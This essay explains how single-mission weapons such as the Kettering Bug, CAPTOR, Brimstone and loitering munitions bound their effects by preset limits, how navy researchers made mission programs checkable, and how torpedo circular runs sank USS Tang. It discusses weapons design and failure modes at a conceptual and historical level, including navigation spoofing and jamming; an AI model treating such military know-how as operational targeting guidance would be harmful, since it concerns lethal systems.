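# Single-mission military robots and munitions: how fixed task programming works and where it fails

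## What a single-mission weapon is and what its limits promise

A single-mission weapon is a robot or munition that carries out one task, set before launch, and is then spent or inert. The category is old and includes torpedoes, mines that switch themselves off, cruise missiles, and one-way attack drones, which fly a preset route to a target and explode there. They all use fixed task programming, which means that people set the instructions before launch and the weapon cannot change them itself. After launch nobody has to steer the weapon, and often nobody can, so any restraint must already be in the instructions, usually as limits on the type of target, the area and the time.

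### A counter and a headwind

One of the first weapons of this kind was the Kettering Bug, a small pilotless biplane that Charles Kettering developed for the US Army in 1918, with Orville Wright working on the airframe. It had a skin of muslin and brown wrapping paper, used a gyroscope to stay steady, and carried about 180 pounds of explosive. Before launch, the crew calculated the distance to the target and set a counter. When the count ran out, the mechanism cut the engine and released the wings, and the Bug fell as a bomb.

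Historians disagree about what the counter counted. Mailes, in *Science at War*, a US Air Force history, says it counted engine revolutions and that a cam dropped at the preset number. NCR World (1970), the magazine of the National Cash Register company, gives the same account. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* describes a small impeller, turned by the passing air, that drove a standard cash-register counter, as does the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *Kettering Aerial Torpedo “Bug”*, mentions only a predetermined length of time.

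The dispute is small, but the versions of the mechanism depend on different assumptions. A clock measures distance only if the craft flies at the planned speed. A count of engine revolutions works only if each propeller turn moves the craft forward by the expected amount. An impeller needs neither condition and comes closest to measuring the distance flown, but only through the air. None of the three measures distance over the ground, which determines whether the craft has reached its target.

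Suppose a crew plans for a craft to fly for one hour at 80 km/h and hit a target 80 km away. A 10 km/h headwind that the crew didn't account for slows it to 70 km/h over the ground, so when the engine stops on schedule, the craft comes down 10 km short. It misses even though the clock, engine and program all worked correctly. An impeller would have produced the same miss, because it would have measured 80 km of travel through the air in that hour.

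In general, the miss equals the error in the wind forecast multiplied by the flight time. As a share of the range, it is the wind error divided by the airspeed. In November 1918, Rear Admiral Ralph Earle predicted that the Navy's own flying bomb, a parallel project, would have a range of up to 75 miles and an accuracy of about 1.5 miles, or 2 per cent of that range. For a craft flying at 100 mph, a 2 mph error in the wind forecast would be enough to cause a miss that large. Earle wrote that the device would be valuable for bombarding cities but of little value against ships or isolated forts.

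The Bug had a bigger problem than wind. Its best-known flight, which most accounts date to 4 October 1918, lasted 45 minutes and covered more than 60 miles in wide circles before the Bug crashed 20 to 25 miles from where it started. A distance counter reads the same after 60 miles of circles as after 60 miles in a straight line. According to Air University, 10 of 14 attempts in Florida a year later failed. The Bug never saw combat. Army engineers kept working on larger craft, and by 1922, according to Mailes, they doubted that any craft could hold a preset course without some equipment to correct it. Their chief soon predicted that radio control would play an important role.

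The still air in the example is a planning assumption, a condition that must hold for a mission limit to have its intended effect. The crew who set the counter made this assumption, perhaps without noticing, and it appears nowhere in the program.

### What people set, and how the weapon stops

The Bug had very few settings, but later weapons have more. The settings that bound a mission are called mission parameters. They are the target type, area, duration, number of attacks, and what to do if no target turns up. The target type is defined by a target profile, which is the sensed features that the weapon treats as its target, such as a radar signal, a sound or a shape.

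*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can be given a target area instead of a particular target. Once there, it looks for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects the radar images of buses, cars and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to judge whether friendly forces or civilians are at risk inside the area and choose the settings accordingly. The missile has no setting that restricts it to areas without civilians, so that limit depends on a judgement the operator makes before the missile reaches the area.

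A weapon that dives into its target can attack only once, because the attack destroys it. The mission then ends without a separate stopping rule, whether the weapon hit the right target or the wrong one. A stopping rule matters when no attack happens. A mine that nobody steps on, or a torpedo that finds no ship, is still a live explosive after its task has lapsed, and something has to switch it off. Most of the loitering weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed cannot be recovered and destroy themselves if they find no relevant target, though some larger models can potentially fly back to base.

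The standard terms for how a munition stops working come from a treaty on land mines and booby-traps, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), and its definitions fit flying and swimming munitions just as well. Self-destruction means a built-in or attached mechanism destroys the munition automatically. Self-neutralisation means a built-in mechanism stops the munition from working but leaves it in one piece. Self-deactivation means the munition becomes inert because an essential part, such as a battery, has permanently run down.

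Self-destruction and self-neutralisation each require a mechanism to work at the right moment after sitting idle for the whole mission. If it fails, the munition stays live, and the failure rate has to be established from test records and clearance work. Self-deactivation requires no such action, because the battery runs down whether or not anything else still works. The treaty requires remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines to have, as far as is feasible, an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and also self-deactivation as a back-up, so that one failed mechanism does not leave a mine active indefinitely.

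An inert munition can still be dangerous, however, because it still contains its explosive when the battery is flat. The treaty also forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device, which goes off when someone tampers with the mine, if the device can keep working after the mine has deactivated. The drafters evidently saw that a deactivated mine could still kill the person who picked it up.

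The treaty's timing also depends on a planning assumption. The back-up feature should leave the mine unable to function once it no longer serves its original military purpose. A battery can't detect when that happens, so someone has to guess how many days the purpose will last and choose a battery to match.

In October 1918, two Navy launches showed how a distance gear and a fuel limit could each fail to end a pilotless flight as planned. On the 17th, the Navy launched a pilotless seaplane with the gear set to 14,000 yards, about 13 km. The gear malfunctioned, and observers last saw the aircraft flying straight and level over the Atlantic, presumably until its fuel ran out. For the next launch, on the 29th, the officer in charge allowed only two gallons in the tank so that the aircraft would run out of fuel if the gear failed again. The catapult threw the petrol to the back of the tank, the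 engine stalled, and the crash destroyed the last of the Navy's purpose-built craft.

Kettering's team tried the same precaution before a demonstration for senior officials, loading what they thought was just enough petrol for a flight of two or three hundred yards. General Henry Arnold, who had watched the early tests, recalled in NCR World that not even Kettering realised how little the Bug needed. A fuel limit therefore also depends on a planning assumption about consumption. But its errors are less serious, because a tank that holds too much still empties eventually, whereas a jammed counter may never trip.

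### A promise with an "if" in it

The safety promise of a single-mission weapon is that its effects will stay within a specified target type, area and time if the planning assumptions hold. People tend to quote the limits without the assumptions, which is understandable because the limits are what the settings contain.

The promise applies only while its assumptions hold, so the weapon does not break it when one of them fails. The craft in the headwind comes down 10 km short, and the program never addressed whether it would land in an empty field or a village. More thorough testing would not have helped much, because a test can check that the counter trips at the set number but cannot check next month's weather.

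The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, is close to a best case for a single-mission weapon. It was a capsule anchored in deep water that held a torpedo and released it when its sonar picked up a hostile submarine. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low. Its reasons are that the sonar logic ignored surface ships and responded only to a particular type of sound, that there were no civilian objects at that depth, and that friendly submarines would know where the minefields lay and avoid them.

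Engineers can test the mine's sonar logic. The other reasons are claims about who goes down there and who has an up-to-date chart. Those claims were probably sound in the Cold War Atlantic. But the mine could have fired on an allied submarine that strayed into the field, or on a civilian submersible if its noise fitted the profile, while working exactly as its designers intended.

In *Autonomous Systems* (2005), Watson and Scheidt of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory call the part of a robot that runs such a mission a plan executor. It takes the system through a sequence of states planned beforehand, and it can respond to trouble only with contingency plans that were also prepared beforehand. They reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that can change their behaviour when something unanticipated happens. Those systems have a layer above the executor that models the surroundings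 and makes a new plan when the old one no longer fits. Watson and Scheidt argue that a system needs this layer in an open environment, meaning one that nobody has modelled completely.

A single-mission weapon has the executor but not the layer above it. It can carry a rule such as "if the navigation signal disappears, abort", which is valuable because it makes the weapon check an assumption that would otherwise go unchecked. But the rule works only if the designers thought of the failure and the weapon can sense it. Boulanin and Verbruggen reached a similar conclusion about the systems in service in 2017, which worked only in situations that their programmers had foreseen and needed a person to supervise them for everything else. A single-mission weapon may have no supervisor after launch, and an opponent may be trying to create a situation the programmers did not foresee, for example by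 using decoys.

The appeal of a fixed mission is that people know beforehand what the program will do. A planning layer that let the craft revise its own plan might well have helped it cope with the headwind, but it would also have made the limits open to revision.

### Limits that depend on a clock and limits that depend on an estimate

Some limits depend on far fewer assumptions than others. If a craft flies at no more than 180 km/h and its clock or fuel tank ends the flight after five hours, it cannot fly more than 900 km through the air, even if its sensors are wrong or someone interferes with them. With a steady tailwind of 30 km/h, it could come down 1,050 km away. But winds have known extremes, so a planner can add a margin for them and still have a firm outer limit.

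Suppose the same craft may attack only within 20 km of a chosen point. It checks this rule using its own estimate of its position, so if the estimate is wrong by 30 km, the check can pass when the craft is 50 km from the point. The rule does not limit this error, and an opponent may be working to increase it. Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals, which leaves the craft to rely on less accurate methods whose errors grow over time. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones and may be worse here, because the estimate can appear normal while it is wrong.

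The clock is a reliable limit, but a very loose one. A circle with a radius of 20 km covers roughly 1,260 square kilometres, while one with a radius of 900 km covers about 2.5 million, some two thousand times as much. When someone says that a weapon will stay in its area, they mean the small circle, and keeping it there depends on sensing. The clock guarantees only that the craft will not end up three countries away and will not still be flying tomorrow.

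The target profile is also a sensed limit. In the American weapons that CNAS describes, an algorithm compares the sensor signal with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacks only if there is a match. Because the algorithm checks only the signal, the planners must again assume that whatever produces it is the target they intended.

A time limit helps indirectly with the sensed limits, because a shorter mission leaves less time for a navigation estimate to drift or for a bus to drive into an area that was empty at launch. A ten-minute limit therefore reduces the distance flown and shortens the period for which all the other assumptions have to stay true.

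### Who picks the target, and why leave out the link

A fire-and-forget weapon guides itself after launch to a target that a person has chosen. (Boulanin and Verbruggen instead apply the term to any guided munition that nobody can redirect in flight.) A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that waits or searches over an area before it attacks. The American Switchblade can do this for ten minutes, and the Israeli Harpy NG for nine hours.

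How a weapon flies does not determine whether a person selects its target. Most loitering munitions have a remote operator who selects the target. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen could identify only four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack a target without human involvement after launch. The Brimstone, a missile rather than a loitering munition, can select a vehicle itself within its assigned area.

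CNAS, using Pentagon terms, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target or a specific group of targets before activating it, and autonomous if the weapon selects what to attack after a person activates it. This follows a 2012 Pentagon directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. CAPTOR is autonomous by this test but not by Watson and Scheidt's, because it had no way to revise its plan. The difference between such tests probably causes some of the confusion in the diplomatic debate, which states hold under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) there works on what it calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

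Planners have to assume more when the weapon selects the target than when a person does. If a person picks out a particular tank, the planners assume that the person has identified it correctly and that the seeker will stay on it throughout the flight. If the person chooses only a class of target and an area, the planners have to assume that everything in the area that fits the profile during the search will be a proper target.

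A radio link would let someone call the weapon off, but militaries have several reasons to want weapons that work without one. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the continuous link to an operator as the one critical weakness that today's drones share. Electronic warfare, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then drift off course or fall. Drones that depend on a link also need crews, which CSIS puts at three to six people for a single small attack drone in Ukraine. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that weapons without a link can reach places that remotely controlled craft could not, such as deep water or airspace where an enemy blocks communications.

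The same militaries do not want to lose control. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the official American view is that some human supervision should always remain. A fixed mission is a compromise between these wishes, in which people exercise control in advance by setting the mission parameters. How far a military will trust that arrangement depends on how much ground and time the parameters cover.

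The United States faced this problem with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. If the search area was closer, it had enough fuel to search a larger one. The tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded the weapon. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders judged the risk of attacking the wrong target too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. Boulanin and Verbruggen also mention technical and cost problems with weapons of this type, and reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to own one that it could not control at all times. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the price and given an enemy something new to attack.

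## A mission program that can be checked in full before launch

People control a fixed mission only before launch, so they need to know everything the program might do once it starts. Nobody can know this for most software, but engineers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, who began building underwater robots in 1990, worked towards mission programs that people can check completely. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) describes a mission so small and rigid that a person can test every branch of it at a desk. The engineers used their vehicles for research and survey work, but they wanted a method that commanders could also use for robots able to kill.

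### Goals with three possible endings

Their standard example starts as a list of orders for a vehicle: search Area A, take an environmental sample there, search Area B, meet a second vehicle in Area C and go to the recovery position. The list assumes that every step succeeds. A human crew that cannot finish a step will ask for guidance or use its judgement. A robot may be able to do neither, so its orders have to say what to do if a step fails.

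Brutzman and colleagues treat each step as a goal that can end in exactly three ways: it succeeds, it fails, or the vehicle abandons it when about to violate a constraint. A constraint is a condition that must hold while the vehicle pursues the goal. In the example, the vehicle must keep its navigation accurate and its safety equipment working, and it must stay either 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. For each way a goal can end, the orders either specify the next goal or end the mission.

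The team at first used only success and failure. They added a third ending, for a task stopped by a constraint, because a planner may want a different response to it. In one test run, the search of Area A fails and the vehicle moves on to Area B. In another, a constraint stops the same search, and the vehicle skips Area B and heads for the rendezvous.

The program that follows these orders leaves searching and steering to two lower layers, in a design modeled on a submarine's chain of command. The top layer, in the captain's role, picks the goal. The middle layer, in the role of the watch officers, works out how to achieve it, and the bottom layer moves the control surfaces and reads the sensors. The top layer waits while the middle layer works, and receives only one of the three endings in return. This keeps the top layer very small. In the programming language Prolog, the engine that runs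 any such mission took 14 lines, and the orders for the example took 28.

People exercise their authority mainly before launch. They write and approve the orders in the same form that the vehicle executes, so no later translation can change their meaning, and whoever approves the orders takes moral and legal responsibility for what follows. On this view, people can reasonably accept that responsibility only if they can foresee the outcomes, which is one reason to keep the mission small. The orders can also reserve a decision for later by making human permission a condition of a goal. Like every other condition, this one must have a yes-or-no answer.

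### Checking a mission of four goals

Suppose an underwater vehicle must find a lost instrument on the seabed and bring it back, but needs an operator's permission before it lifts anything. The table sets out this mission, with permission as a separate goal (Goal 2). That goal succeeds if the operator agrees and fails if the operator refuses or does not answer within half an hour.

| Goal | Success | Failure | Constraint about to be violated |
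|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the instrument | Go to 2 | Go to 4 | End: surface and wait |
| 2. Surface and ask permission to lift it | Go to 3 | Go to 4 | End: surface and wait |
| 3. Lift the instrument | Go to 4 | Go to 4 | End: surface and wait |
| 4. Return to the ship | End: mission complete | End: surface and wait | End: surface and wait |

Four goals with three endings each give 12 transitions, of which six lead to another goal and six end the mission. To show that every path ends, a checker confirms that no cell is blank and that every "go to" points to a higher-numbered goal. The vehicle can then only move down the table, so the mission ends after at most four goals. If no numbering of the goals makes every "go to" point to a higher number, the mission contains a loop.

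Counting backwards from goal 4 gives the number of different runs. A vehicle starting goal 4 has three possible runs ahead of it. From goal 3 there are 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, from goal 2 there are 7 + 3 + 1 = 11, and from goal 1 there are 11 + 3 + 1 = 15, few enough for a person to act out in an afternoon.

To check that the vehicle can't lift the instrument without permission, the checker deletes the one transition that represents permission, from goal 2 to goal 3, and traces what the vehicle can still reach. From goal 1 it can reach goals 2 and 4 and the endings, but not goal 3, so every run that includes a lift must first have received a yes. Suppose a planner who worries about poor radio reception changes the failure cell of goal 2 to "go to 3", so that the vehicle can carry on if nobody answers. The same test now shows that the vehicle can reach goal 3 without a yes. The planner meant to allow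 only for silence, but the failure cell also covers refusal, so the vehicle would lift the instrument even after a no.

A mission with only four goals could still run forever, since in principle a search might never finish. The Monterey team therefore times each task and counts it as failed when its time runs out. If the limits here are three hours, half an hour, one hour and two hours, the mission can last at most six and a half hours, as long as the clock works.

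A larger mission has far more possible runs but takes only a little more work to check. If a mission has ten goals and all three endings of each goal lead to the next, it has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible runs, and a person trying one a minute would need 41 days of nonstop work. Both checks need to cover only the mission's 30 transitions, because the next goal depends only on the current goal and how it ended. Brutzman and colleagues still ask planners to keep missions small enough for a person to test exhaustively, and they rule out loops, goals that nothing leads to, and dead ends.

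### Tests at a desk and at sea

The team rehearsed missions with a person standing in for the vehicle. The program announced a goal, the tester typed a letter for success, failure or constraint, and the program announced the next one. In one run the tester reported a constraint every time, and the program moved from the search to the rendezvous to the return to base, then aborted. The top layer receives the same three answers whether they come from a person or a vehicle, so a desk test of that layer is fair. The team got corresponding results in COMBATXXI, a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use. An abort ends the program but leaves a real vehicle in the water, so the orders must specify what condition it should be in.

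The tests at sea did not include the third ending. Phoenix, a craft about six feet long, ran its missions in the 1990s by a different method, in which the program deduced its next step from a set of rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the team came to see the method as seriously limited, because nobody could test everything the program might deduce, and a hidden contradiction among the rules could make the vehicle unpredictable. Its larger successor, Aries, ran missions with success and failure branches in simulation and in Monterey Bay. At that point the team had not yet thought of the third ending, and the three-ending runs they describe took place in simulation.

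They also wrote formal rules so that software could reject a badly formed mission automatically. Under one rule, a vehicle may take on a mission only if it can recognise every constraint in it. The rule language was designed for linking data on the web and could not express everything the team needed. The team had to put the ban on a goal following itself into separate software, and was still working out how to state the rules that cover every goal or every constraint. Follow-up work has stayed close to this plan. A Naval Postgraduate School (2020) report, sponsored by Raytheon Missiles & Defense, describes three steps of validating, simulating and implementing mission orders. The school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, a later project, studies four standard maritime missions with simulated playback.

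### Where the proof stops

The exhaustive check proves that the program will follow its table, but it cannot prove that the vehicle will report the right ending. In the lost-instrument mission, the vehicle lifts only after the program has recorded a yes. If the radio software misreads a garbled message as a yes, the vehicle lifts without permission even though the program has followed its plan exactly.

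The check also cannot cover most of the middle layer. The Monterey team concede that nobody can test even a simple search routine on every possible terrain. They answer that a routine that breaks down counts as a failure, and the table already has a cell for failure. This seems right when the routine stops or runs out of time, but it does not help when the routine wrongly reports success.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) gives some idea of how often a failure might go unnoticed, even with software dedicated to catching failures. On a real robot that packed reels, its monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In a simulated sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12. It raised no false alarms in 40 trials of each task. Those are good results, but the three failures it missed on the real robot matter most here, because a mission program would go on to the next goal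 as if the last one had worked.

A cell or a setting can also be wrong from the start. In one version of the Monterey team's worked example, the text describes a search between 25 and 50 metres deep, but the mission file sets the limits at 25 and 75 metres. Both searches are valid, so a check of the mission's structure would not reveal the discrepancy.

A robot may also meet situations that nobody put into its program. Harmon and Gage (1984), of the US Navy's ocean systems laboratory in San Diego, warned in *Current Technical Research Issues of Autonomous Robots Employed in Combat* that a robot's behaviour at the edges becomes critical as the situation departs from its "designed task domain", the range of situations its designers had in mind. They asked how anyone should program an infantry robot to tell a deaf nun from a Soviet soldier pretending to be a deaf nun. Designers can't dismiss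 such a case as rare once an opponent learns about it, because the robot might then, as Harmon and Gage added, face 10,000 soldiers dressed as nuns.

The three endings do not avoid this objection, because a situation registers as a failure only if it breaks a listed constraint or stops a goal. Suppose divers are working beside the lost instrument, and nobody listed divers as a constraint. The search succeeds, and the operator, who cannot see the divers, approves the lift. The program records a completed mission even though the lift injures someone.

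A robot can end up outside the task domain it was designed for even without enemy action. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) noted with approval that deployed forces often used unmanned systems in ways that neither the requirements nor the engineers had anticipated.

Spacecraft engineers have probably had the most success with planning responses in advance. According to Watson and Scheidt, they generally analysed a mission's possible events exhaustively, designed a response to each, and kept the whole system simple. This worked well for many years, but spacecraft in deep space don't face an enemy trying to surprise them.

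### Monitors that look for the edge

Harmon and Gage asked that a robot recognise when it can no longer do its task and tell its user. The constraints in the Monterey design do part of this, but only for conditions that someone has listed. Engineers have since developed run-time monitors, which are programs that check a robot while it works and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the alarm transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. The paper's own monitor, for swarms of surveillance drones, produced scores of 0 and 100 per cent in a controlled simulation where the true state was known. The paper cautions that these scores do not measure how well the monitor would detect trouble in operation.

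*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types by what they check, using the example of software that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The first type checks the stated operating conditions, such as weather or position. The second checks whether an image resembles the software's training images. The third checks the software's internal states or outputs for signs that it is about to make a mistake.

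Like the list of constraints, a monitor of operating conditions covers only what someone thought to list, and it can also miss a failure that happens when every condition is within limits. Comparing a scene with the training images can flag one that nobody listed, but this is only a rough guide to error because the software may cope with a strange image and fail on a familiar one. A more direct check is to look inside the software. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even though the software's internal representation lacks the features it relies on, and proposes discarding the answer in that case. None of these checks provides the proof available for a table of goals, because the software is a neural network and nobody can test all its branches.

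*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) addresses a case for ships that is close to that of the unlisted divers. It notes that conventional ship autonomy works from geometry, so it cannot interpret a flag that means there are divers in the water. In the paper's system, a fast monitor raises an alarm at an unusual scene. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, then either picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has already screened to keep the vessel on water, or keeps the vessel in place until an operator takes over. The model has to recognise an open-ended range of dangers but can choose only from a short list of actions. It chose better than rules based on geometry alone on 40 harbour scenes, and the whole chain worked in one run on the water. These tests show that the idea is feasible but give little indication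 of how often the system would miss a hazard.

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the problem. A ship can often hold its position while it waits for an operator to take control. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that operators need more than 20 seconds to do this on highly automated inland vessels, and surveys suggesting that they need minutes on merchant ships.

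A walking robot has much less time. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) predicted every fall in simulation, but under the hardest pushes its confident warning came on average only 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. The paper's prediction of fewer failures on real hardware is also based on a planning assumption, that the real robot is well within the range of the simulations. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses the related problem that a humanoid can get into positions from which its stopping routine cannot stop it safely.

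*RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors by counting an alarm as useful only if an effective intervention is still available and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A monitor can therefore be judged only together with the action it triggers. The experiments were all simulated, and in all 262 failures the robot ran out of time, with no hardware collisions or damage. The false-alarm rates may not carry over to tasks the monitors have not seen.

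Designers can prepare more than one fallback. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that a robot with no safe action left should first brake, then back up to its last acceptable state, then make a new plan, and finally ask a person for help. The paper treats braking as always available because engineers will have verified it in advance for every state in the robot's operating envelope. A robot that has left its tested conditions may well be outside that envelope, where the guarantee no longer holds. The paper also asks developers to report how often a robot uses these fallbacks, since a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is of little use.

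*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a single sensing fault can undermine both the decision to permit an action and the fallback for when the action goes wrong. For example, a vehicle with spoofed navigation can wrongly pass its search-area check and then return to the wrong place.

Stopping is not always the right response. Watson and Scheidt cited the New Horizons probe, whose radio signals would take up to four hours to reach Earth from Pluto. They noted that the usual responses to an anomaly might be inappropriate during the flyby.

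In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents, developers' most common way of handling a violation or error was to notify a human operator, at 30 per cent, followed by handing control to the operator, at 20 per cent. A single-mission weapon without a radio link cannot notify an operator or hand over control.

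## Torpedoes that must become harmless when they miss

A weapon can become harmless when its task fails, even if it cannot signal for help. Hague Convention VIII, which governments signed on 18 October 1907, deals mainly with sea mines but also requires torpedoes to become harmless when they miss. It took effect on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907).

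Article 1 requires torpedoes to become harmless when they have missed their mark. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and unanchored ones must do so within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The US State Department's Office of the Historian publishes the article in English.

A torpedo that misses and stays afloat with a live warhead is in effect a drifting mine. A contact mine explodes against any hull that touches it, including a neutral ship's. Neutral captains can keep clear of anchored mines if someone tells them where the minefield is, but no chart will help them avoid a drifting one. In a steady current of one knot, a mine travels 24 nautical miles a day and could be 700 miles away within a month. If it becomes harmless after an hour, it will have drifted only one mile by then.

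To comply with each ban, a weapon needs something to trigger its disarming. A drifting mine can use a clock, and an anchored mine can use the loss of its mooring. A torpedo of that period had no way to detect a miss, so the nearest substitute was the end of its run. If its power has run out and the warhead has not exploded, it has missed and should sink or disarm itself. The Mark 14, the standard US submarine torpedo for most of the Second World War, could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. A run of that length takes just under three minutes.

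The treaty had less legal force than its wording suggests. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and that it is strictly relevant only to contact mines, not to modern mines that react to a ship without touching it. The article still says the convention influenced customary law on sea mines. The amended Protocol II later set a similar requirement for some land mines.

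### What can happen before a miss

The rule applies only after a torpedo misses. Until then, a torpedo that runs straight will hit whatever crosses its path. On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired at a tanker and a transport in a Japanese convoy off the Chinese coast. A destroyer passed close to the transport's stern, headed for Tang and blew up. Commander Richard O'Kane wrote in his U.S. Navy patrol report, *U.S.S. TANG (SS 306)*, that the destroyer had either run into his third torpedo or come under fire from its own side.

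If the torpedo destroyed the ship, it did so while running exactly as set, though nobody had aimed at that ship. In an enemy convoy this was a bonus, but a neutral ship in the same place would also have been destroyed. Twelve days earlier, Tang's crew had met a lighted hospital ship, inspected it at close range and left it alone. A torpedo already in the water could not have made that check. Anti-ship missiles that go on to find a second target raise a similar problem.

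A torpedo can also hit the submarine that fired it. American submarines did not have to point directly at their targets, because the torpedo could turn after launch. According to Amusing Planet (2019), a popular history site, the crew set the angle of the turn, called the gyro angle, while the torpedo was still in the tube. After launch, the torpedo ran straight for a short distance, then its gyroscope turned it onto the new course and it straightened out. In a circular run, the torpedo keeps turning and can come back to the submarine.

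### The last torpedo of USS Tang

Later that night, Tang went back to finish off the transport, which had stopped but was not sinking. The crew had spent about an hour inspecting the last two torpedoes. They pulled each one partly out of its tube, ventilated the battery, examined the gyroscope and checked that the steering gear moved freely. O'Kane then pointed the submarine so that neither torpedo would need to turn.

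The 23rd torpedo of the patrol ran straight towards the transport from about 900 yards. The 24th, an electric Mark 18, curved sharply to the left as soon as it left the tube and then broke the surface. The men on the bridge watched its glowing wake turn through about 180 degrees. O'Kane called for emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo hit Tang near the stern about 20 seconds after firing.

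The warhead had a safeguard against exploding too close to the submarine. The U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a chapter in a 1949 study of submarine damage, describes a small impeller that turned as the torpedo moved through the water and should have armed the warhead after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. This protects the submarine only if the torpedo runs fairly straight. On a tight curve, it can travel 200 yards and still be much closer than that to the submarine. At its rated 29 knots, Tang's torpedo would have covered about 330 yards in its 20-second run, so it was probably armed for the last 130 yards. The Kettering Bug's distance counter was useless for the same reason when the aircraft flew in circles.

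Tang sank in 180 feet of water. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)* lists 87 crew members and marks nine as survivors, so 78 men died. Three of the survivors had been on the bridge and one escaped from the flooded conning tower. The other five were among 13 men who left the sunken submarine through an escape trunk in the forward torpedo room. The Japanese held all nine as prisoners until the end of the war.

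### How sure the Navy is

Tang's own torpedo almost certainly sank it, because the men on the bridge saw the torpedo turn. Neither O'Kane nor the 1949 study names a mechanical fault that would explain the turn, and O'Kane stressed that the previous 23 torpedoes had all run perfectly and that 22 had hit.

The evidence for USS Tullibee, lost north of Palau on 26 March 1944, is much thinner. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tullibee (SS 284)* is based on the account of the only survivor, gunner's mate Clifford Kuykendall. He was on the bridge when the submarine approached a transport through squalls and fired two torpedoes from 3,000 yards. A minute or two later, a violent explosion shook the boat, and he found himself in the water. He heard shouting for about ten minutes, then nothing. The other 79 men on the crew list died. A Japanese escort ship picked him up the next morning, and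 he spent the rest of the war as a prisoner.

Kuykendall was sure that a torpedo had turned back, although he did not report seeing it. The crew knew the escorts' range and bearing, so he could rule them out. His reasoning is plausible, though the timing is slightly hard to explain. Tang's torpedo came back in 20 seconds, and this one would have taken at least three times as long. A wider circle or a second lap after a near miss could explain the delay.

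The main text of the U.S. Navy's *Submarine Report* (1949) treats the cause as settled. Of the 52 American submarines it counts as lost during the war, it attributes two losses to malfunctions of the submarines' own torpedoes. Its appendix, the U.S. Navy's *Tabular Summary of U.S. Submarine Losses During World War II*, grades its conclusions on both Tang and Tullibee as "certain". However, the Tullibee entry also states that there was no conclusive evidence and that a circular run was "quite likely".

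The grade probably reflects the kind of evidence the compilers had. They defined "certain" as based on survivors' reports or a known training schedule, and Tullibee had a survivor. "Quite likely" better describes what the Navy knew. The compilers also thought a third submarine, Growler, might have been sunk by one of its own torpedoes, but they listed depth charges as the probable cause.

Circular runs were more common than these losses suggest. Amusing Planet reports at least thirty documented cases from American submarines, although it is a popular site and therefore a weak source. Most of those torpedoes must have missed the submarine that fired them.

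### Safeguards and what they assume

By 1949 the Navy was developing a device to prevent circular runs. Such a safeguard generally compares the torpedo's heading with its launch heading and shuts the torpedo down if it has turned too far back towards the submarine. The torpedo then becomes harmless before its run ends.

A device that makes a torpedo harmless if it turns back toward the submarine that fired it must keep working when the steering fails. If the device and the steering rely on the same gyroscope and it sticks, the device may register a straight course while the torpedo circles. The device also protects the submarine only if it is still roughly behind the torpedo, and it does not protect a friendly ship off to one side, which the torpedo could hit without turning back.

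The device also rules out any attack that requires the torpedo to turn back. This hardly matters for a torpedo that should run straight. But a homing torpedo, which steers towards the sound of its target, may have to reverse course to follow a ship or circle to search for one, so a heading limit that could have saved Tang might shut it down when it was working correctly.

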